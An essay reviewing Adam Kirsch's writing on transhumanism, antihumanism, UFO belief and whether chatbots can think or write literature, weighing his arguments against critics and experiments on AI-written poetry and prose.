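Kirsch thinks people will find these ideas attractive because they involve so much sacrifice. He told City Journal that those who no longer believe traditional religion still want to know what they are living for. Both groups tell them to make way for something better, whether animals and plants or intelligent machines. They ask the whole species to give itself up, much as a monk gives up sex and money to show his devotion to a higher ideal. In The Atlantic, Kirsch calls this "the logic of sacrifice" and says it doesn't require a heaven, so he expects it to appeal to people who are committed to science but long for an absolute moral demand.

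The theory fits the antihumanists well but, as Rubin points out, it fits many transhumanists badly, because they mostly promise immortality, choice and pleasure rather than sacrifice. Kurzweil, for example, wrote that he took 250 supplements a day to stay alive until technology could reverse ageing. Kirsch's account does fit people who would hand the world to an AI and expect nothing in return. Cooper adds that antihumanists think humanity is wicked, while transhumanists tend to think it immature, and could hardly trust a wicked species to design its own successors.

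Kirsch argues that the new ideas could change the world even if their predictions don't come true. He notes that in the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus promises that some of his listeners will live to see him come in his kingdom. They didn't, at least not in any straightforward sense, but Christianity still changed the world. Kirsch expects the new ideas to sharpen existing political divisions over birth rates, energy and the authority of scientists, and to appeal most to secular and highly educated people.

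### Does he defend humanity?

Kirsch told City Journal that he was "not arguing for" these ideas and "not even arguing against" them, and Lemann introduces him as an observer of posthumanism rather than its champion. That is accurate for most of the book, but he occasionally takes sides. He says that transhumanists have "an innate tendency to overpromise". Kurzweil, for example, expected the technology to reverse ageing in the 2010s. Kirsch calls the glee of writers like MacCormack "outrageous". He also predicts that editing the genes of embryos will become a normal part of prenatal care, much as in vitro fertilisation has become ordinary after some eight million births.

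Kirsch's sharpest criticism is of an opponent of transhumanism, the bioethicist Leon Kass, who argued that disgust at something like human cloning can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Kirsch answers that most people once felt the same disgust at homosexuality and at marriage between races, and that Kass silences reason "when it most needs to be heard". Rubin says this misreads Kass, who never claimed that all disgust is wise and treated it as a reason to start thinking. Rubin is right about Kass, but someone still has to argue which kinds of disgust are justified, and any objection will then rest on those arguments. Kirsch offers one on Kass's behalf, suggesting that Kass is really defending the value of striving, since there would be no glory in being Mozart if genetic engineering made everyone better than Mozart.

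Kirsch discusses the humanist response in his last chapter, "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare". He writes that "neither literature nor liberalism can flourish in a posthuman future". But he thinks that if humanists set an arbitrary limit to progress, they behave like reactionaries and betray the freedom, reason and moral autonomy they claim to honour. In his view, religious believers can accept limits because they serve something more important than themselves, while secular humanists have nothing comparable to serve. The book ends with the hope that we are not unlucky enough to belong to "the last generation". Nine years earlier, Kirsch had told humanists that resisting new technology was "intellectual responsibility", not Luddism.

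Rubin considers this a surrender and says that Kirsch has "effectively joined" the people he describes. That goes too far, since calling it bad luck to see humanity disappear, as Kirsch does, isn't recommending it. In *Trans Antihumanism*, published in Academic Questions, the journal of the National Association of Scholars, David Randall (2023) reads the same pages as a warning. He thinks Kirsch takes the ideas' assumptions too seriously but is right to fear their appeal to elites. He also doubts that disgust will save us. He argues that people are more likely to leave their bodies behind because the alternative is more fun than because they hate being human, so humanists need to explain what is delightful about human life.

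Even if Rubin is wrong about Kirsch's sympathies, he is right that the defence is missing. He observes that everyone dies and nobody thinks this justifies suicide or murder, so the certainty that our species will end some day is no argument for ending it. He also asks whether the advocates of extinction really stand for freedom and moral autonomy. Judging by Kirsch's own material, they often don't. The transhumanists he quotes defend a person's right to change his own body, even to have green skin if he likes. That right doesn't extend to building a machine that might depose everyone else. A humanist who wants to forbid such a machine is protecting other people's choices, so the limit would not be arbitrary.

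In Commonweal, which ran a symposium on the book in November 2023, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender wrote that it ends "not with a bang but a whimper". He blames Kirsch's idea of humanism, which makes the individual human being the source of all value. Meilaender thinks that human life has value because God took on a human body, and that birth, ageing and death give a life its shape. He borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of 60 and a girl of 9 are at very different stages of life, but at 10,060 and 10,009 the difference would hardly matter. A secular humanist could also use this example, since it doesn't depend on theology, but it is a stronger argument against living for ten thousand years than against a drug that adds twenty.

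Kirsch could have replied with an argument from his 2014 essay. If the value of thinking lies in the experience of it, a machine that gets better results does not make people obsolete, any more than a faster reader makes a slower one pointless. This reply would be weaker if machines came to have experiences too, but it would still give people a reason to go on existing alongside them. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly calls human obsolescence a "category error". He also complains that Kirsch hardly mentions capitalism, although employers and investors decide whom a technology will displace. Kirsch had been more alert to this in 2020, when he wrote about a virtual elite and its servants.

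### Apocalypse and aliens

Kirsch wrote again about the end of the world in *Apocalypse, Constantly* (2025), an essay in The Atlantic on two books about how people imagine the future. He begins with a television episode he saw when he was nine, in which a woman who can stop time looks up at nuclear missiles frozen in the air. She can either let them fall or live alone for ever. He argues that "self-accusation" makes such stories modern. In older stories, God or a comet destroyed the world and people could do nothing about it. If nuclear weapons or AI ended the world, people would be to blame for the disaster as well as its victims.

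He dates the fear of obsolescence to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with one human left alive. He draws a firmer conclusion than he did in 2023. When a danger is real, he writes, it matters all the more that we don't frighten ourselves into thinking it inevitable. He has climate change and nuclear war mainly in mind, but the point applies at least as well to AI, because people would have to build the machines that replaced them and could decide not to.

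His next book, *We Want to Believe*, came out on 25 August 2026. In *'We Want to Believe' book explores the reality of UFOs*, a 2026 interview, he told Jeff Spry that his interest began in 2017, when newspapers reported on UFO videos from the Pentagon. Kirsch would have liked the reports to be true, but he concluded that they weren't. He used David Hume's test for miracles, which holds that it is always more likely that a witness made a mistake than that a miracle happened. He also separates evidence from testimony, which is only someone's account of what happened. In an extract published by Literary Hub as *What Fascination With UFOs Reveals About Conspiratorial Thinking in America* (2026), he describes an airline pilot who reported two shapes, each up to a mile long, over the English Channel in 2007. Kirsch finds it hard to believe that only one pilot would notice such things in such a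 crowded place.

This approach is stricter than the one he took to the transhumanists, whose predictions he treated as significant whether or not they came true, and it gives him firmer grounds for criticism. According to Rosen (2026), in *Is the Truth Really Out There?*, Kirsch faults the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb, who thinks an object detected in 2017 could have been an alien spacecraft, for letting belief follow "how we would like it to be". He could have made much the same criticism of Kurzweil.

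Kirsch again gives a largely religious explanation for the belief that aliens have visited. About 40 per cent of Americans now hold this belief, according to Kirkus Reviews (2026), whereas most rejected it at the end of the last century. As Lemann summarises the explanation, people miss a higher power and no longer trust the authorities who might have stood in for one. Kirsch also argues that an experience gets its meaning from a community that agrees on it, so a witness looks for people who will take the story seriously, much as a convert looks for a congregation.

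Kirsch later added loneliness to his account of transhumanism. He had noted in his 2023 book that transhumanists tend to doubt we will ever meet aliens, and that our future would matter less to the universe if other minds existed. People who believe in UFOs want there to be other minds, and AI might provide some. Kirsch told Keen (2026) in *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?* that "we might have invented the aliens that we've been looking for".

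He also suggests a grim reason why no other civilisation has contacted us, which is that others may have existed and destroyed themselves. He writes, "Any species powerful enough to escape its planet is powerful enough to destroy it." This argument is weak by the standard he applies to UFOs, because ours is the only species anyone has been able to study, and it still exists.

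## What does he say about AI and writing, and does the argument hold?

Kirsch has written two essays about chatbots as writers. He argues in "LiteratureGPT" that a program that speaks fluently need not have a mind, and in "Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic" that such a program cannot write literature.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which assign a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of existing writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer confirms are correct. Kirsch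 explains chatbots by the first stage, but the second also matters to his argument about stories.

### Fluent speech without a mind

The first essay, *LiteratureGPT*, appeared in the journal Liberties in January 2024, but Kirsch describes the chatbots of 2023. He begins with their errors. A New York Times reporter had asked ChatGPT when the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in the paper. ChatGPT cited an article of 10 July 1956 about a conference at Dartmouth. Google's chatbot, Bard, gave the same answer, placed the article on the front page and quoted from it. The conference took place, but the Times never ran the article. In June 2023 a federal judge fined lawyers whose brief relied on such inventions, known as hallucinations.

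Kirsch treats AI hallucinations as Freudian slips in reverse. Freud thought a slip of the tongue exposed feelings the speaker was hiding. A hallucination, Kirsch argues, shows that the program has nothing to hide, because its speech is "all surface" and expresses no knowledge or belief. The program has learned which words tend to follow which, but not what they refer to, or even what it means for a word to refer to something.

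He compares this condition with Jacques Derrida's famous claim, made in 1967, that there is nothing outside the text. Kirsch had avoided Derrida's kind of literary theory at Harvard. As he explains, Derrida meant that a reader of Rousseau's *Confessions* can't get from the words to the people, even if those people existed, because words take their meaning from their differences from other words, in a chain that never reaches the things themselves. Kirsch thinks this is literally true of a chatbot.

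The errors alone don't establish that. People with certain memory disorders also give detailed, confident and false accounts of their past, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. A hallucination shows that a model can produce a fluent sentence with no knowledge behind it, but not whether there is knowledge behind its correct answers. Kenneth Li and colleagues examined a small version of that question in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

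So a model that only learned to predict text had formed a kind of map of what the text was about. A board of 64 squares is far simpler than the world, and having a map isn't the same as having experiences. But "all surface" is too strong a description of how these programs work.

### Descartes and Turing

Kirsch's more interesting argument is about why people took language as a sign of a mind. Descartes observed that from his window he saw only hats and coats, which might have been covering machines, but he judged that they were men. He thought that even if a machine imitated the human body perfectly, people could still tell it from a man because it could never arrange words to declare its thoughts to others. Kirsch points out that the opposite has happened, since engineers can build a program that talks like a person but still can't build a robot that passes for one up close.

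In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing turned this view of language into a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and if the computer can pass for the person, it counts as thinking. Perlow (2023), in *AI didn’t ruin chess; it won’t ruin poetry*, recalls that Turing imagined opening the test with a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the machine would decline, saying it "never could write poetry".

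Kirsch reasons that if people believe in other minds because others can describe their own minds in words, then a machine that does the same has an equal right to be believed, and its lack of neurons proves nothing. He gives two reasons why most people still don't say that chatbots think. One is that they trust computer scientists, who say that the programs can't yet produce anything like a mind. The other is that modern literature and philosophy have taught them to see the self as a product of language instead of its source, so they no longer infer a speaker from fluent speech.

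The second reason could just as easily support the chatbots, because if language produces the self, a program with an excellent command of language looks like a better candidate for having one. The public's doubt also has a simpler explanation. A model has learned from countless sentences in which people describe their feelings, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. Descartes wasn't imagining a machine that had learned from such sentences. Kirsch reports that Bard claimed to experience happiness and fear, and he doesn't believe the claim.

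Chatbots have improved a great deal since Kirsch wrote. The ChatGPT of 2023 carried a warning that it might be wrong about events after 2021. Its successors can search the web, run code to check an answer and work with images and speech. They still hallucinate, though access to a newspaper's archive reduces the need for guesswork. None of these changes shows that a chatbot has an inner life, so Kirsch's account of chatbots' errors is more outdated than his doubts about their minds.

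### The city of Vey

Two and a half years later, he tried AI as a storyteller. In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, published in The Atlantic on 15 June, Kirsch (2026) begins with Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who thought he could recognise a criminal by his jaw. Readers who try to spot AI writing by its dashes, or by sentences of the form "it's not X; it's Y", are making a similar mistake. Human writers use these too, and the models will learn to avoid them. Kirsch proposes looking for something deeper than these quirks.

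Kirsch asked ChatGPT for a story about the triumph of evil. It produced one set in Vey, a city built around an enormous clock. The clock's keeper, Corvin, controls the flow of time and so everything that happens there. Kirsch then asked for a retelling in a "more literary style", and ChatGPT made the sentences longer and added some temple squares. When he asked for Jane Austen's style, ChatGPT declined to copy an author exactly, then offered a version in a Regency manner. This version included noble families, but they had no effect on the plot, and most of Austen's heroines are not aristocrats.

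Each time, the lesson was that people give up their freedom too easily. A plain request for a story produced more cheerful lessons. In one story, a frog solves the mystery of a missing lily pad by listening to everyone. In another, a lighthouse keeper prevents a shipwreck and turns down the king's reward. Kirsch says that no amount of prompting seemed to shake the idea that a story must be edifying.

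Kirsch builds a general theory on this trial. He argues that a writer's style comes from a particular way of experiencing the world, which is why Austen's irony differs so much from Dickens's exaggeration. ChatGPT will write in any style, so it has no fixed self. It repeats the patterns in existing texts, so its morals are the ones people always repeat to each other. Human writers also depend on conventions, but they can find new things to say by checking language against their experience of reality, which is too varied for language to exhaust. A model has no such experience, so Kirsch concludes that AI writing never challenges the way we think and "can't do so, even if you explicitly ask it to".

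### From a habit to an impossibility

A few prompts to one chatbot can show that it has a habit, but they can't show that every language model must have the same one. The three versions of Vey are especially weak evidence because Kirsch asked for retellings. A faithful retelling keeps the plot, and the lesson about freedom is part of this plot. The frog and the lighthouse keeper are better evidence because the request didn't call for a moral.

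Even there, his explanation may be wrong. Plenty of published fiction has no moral, or a repellent one, so a program that only imitated its training text should sometimes write a bleak or pointless story. The uplift could come from the second stage of training, in which developers reward the answers that people rate highly. Kirsch says that a model isn't trying to please anyone, because it has no wants, but training can favour pleasing answers even so. If this is the cause, developers could train the habit out, and the trial is better evidence about a commercial product than about machine writing in general.

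Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT on its own prose: "from the inside, there is no experience of style at all". By his own theory, this sentence is only a probable continuation of his question. He rightly discounted Bard's claim to have emotions, and he should have discounted ChatGPT's denial of experiencing style for the same reason.

Many other writers have argued this way. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* names the genre the "AI-and-I essay" and counts more than a dozen examples in The New Yorker within four months. Stephen Marche had already complained in The Atlantic's *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (2023) that almost every article on the subject goes from one try of ChatGPT to a prediction about a catastrophe or a whole industry. Kirsch's prediction is more cheerful than most, but he reaches it in the same way.

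### What readers prefer

Controlled experiments are better evidence of what the models can do. *Technologies of Literature*, a scholarly essay from December 2025, opens with one published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in the poet's style. The poets ranged from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or a machine 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to take the machine's poems for human ones. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and they generally rated the machine's poems higher.

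Kirsch could accept all of this. The participants were not experts, and Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems because these were easier to understand. Kirsch would expect roughly that from a program that supplies the familiar. The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* similarly distinguishes taste from preference, and predicts that people who don't read poetry will increasingly say that AI writes it well.

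A 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon is harder to reconcile with his argument, because it included expert readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, graduates of creative writing programmes and three leading chatbots imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio for the quality of the AI's writing was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style.

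The first result supports Kirsch's low opinion of the ordinary chatbot, and the second shows that its flat style is not a fixed property of language models. With different training data, the same technology wrote passages that trained readers preferred to the work of trained writers. But the task was to imitate styles that people had already invented, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could invent one.

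Readers have begun to argue about whole stories as well as short passages. In May 2026 critics alleged that winners of the Commonwealth Prize, whose stories Granta had published, had used AI. The Republic of Letters' *Error Message* welcomed the row because it moved discussion from what machines might write to what they had written, and to why people were rewarding it. If the allegations are true, experienced judges didn't find these stories as banal as the one about the frog, though a person using AI may have supplied whatever the judges admired.

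### Novelty and experience

Outside literature, machines have produced things that nobody expected. Kirsch wrote an essay for The Atlantic about the Chilean novelist Benjamín Labatut, whose *The MANIAC* (2023) ends with the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired as brilliant. AlphaGo, which was not a language model, had learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, so it was not limited to what those games could teach it.

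The same is now true in mathematics. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture, which concerns which problems computers can solve even approximately, had been a famous open problem. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on it for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. If Kirsch means that a model can only repeat the patterns in its training texts, this proof refutes him.

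Kirsch's best reply is that he meant a particular kind of novelty. He defines a great writer as someone who uses language in new ways "to communicate new kinds of experiences". A proof can be new and correct without anyone having lived through anything, but on this view a poem about grief depends on someone having grieved. The idea goes back at least to 1950, when Turing discussed an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, quoted in PN Review. Jefferson wouldn't grant that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, taken strictly, this standard would stop us from crediting other people with thoughts, since nobody can feel what another person feels.

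The narrower claim is much stronger. If a model has no experiences, it can't communicate its own, however good its sentences are. But its writing might still change how a reader sees things. Novelists describe wars they never fought in and centuries they know only from documents, and readers learn from them. Kirsch could reply that these novelists still know fear and hunger at first hand. That is a reason to expect human writers to do it better, but it doesn't show that a text made from other people's accounts must be stale.

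The claim is also in some tension with his criticism of the confessional poets, whom he judges by their craft and not by what they suffered. He could answer that experience is necessary but not sufficient. But a critic who judges the finished poem would then need to identify what writing lacks without that experience, and even expert readers didn't reliably do so in the blind comparisons.

### Photography and painting

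Kirsch nevertheless thinks that machine writing is a great opportunity for literature. He compares it to photography, which could produce an exact likeness more easily than any painter. Painters responded by turning to things a camera couldn't do, and the results included impressionism and cubism. He hopes writers will leave the predictable sentences to machines and say what only a person with experience can say.

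AI has already taken over some predictable writing. The Common Reader cites a study that found signs of AI writing in 24 per cent of press releases and 15 per cent of job postings by September 2024. But a nineteenth-century camera couldn't imitate impressionist painting, whereas a language model can learn a new prose style as soon as there are books in it to train on. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of imitating an author at $81. A writer who invents a style to be different from AI may therefore not stay different for long.

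Photography also became an art in its own right, as Kirsch knows from writing a book of poems about August Sander's portraits. Some writers already use language models to make art. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a writer with seven published books, whose novel had run into trouble after 2017, reports that AI made writing fun again. This writer works with the machine, whereas Kirsch hopes writers will do what it can't.

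In *Culture as Counterculture* (2026), a collection of essays from Oxford University Press, Kirsch describes another way for an art to survive. Booksellers list its release as 15 October 2026 in the United States and 14 January 2027 in Britain. The publisher's abstract includes the literary abilities of ChatGPT among the book's subjects. Kirsch argues that classical music has become a defiant counterculture, which people pursue for its own sake, because it has lost its old authority. Literature could go the same way if machines supply most of what people read. It would then have fewer readers, and they would have to care who had written a book.
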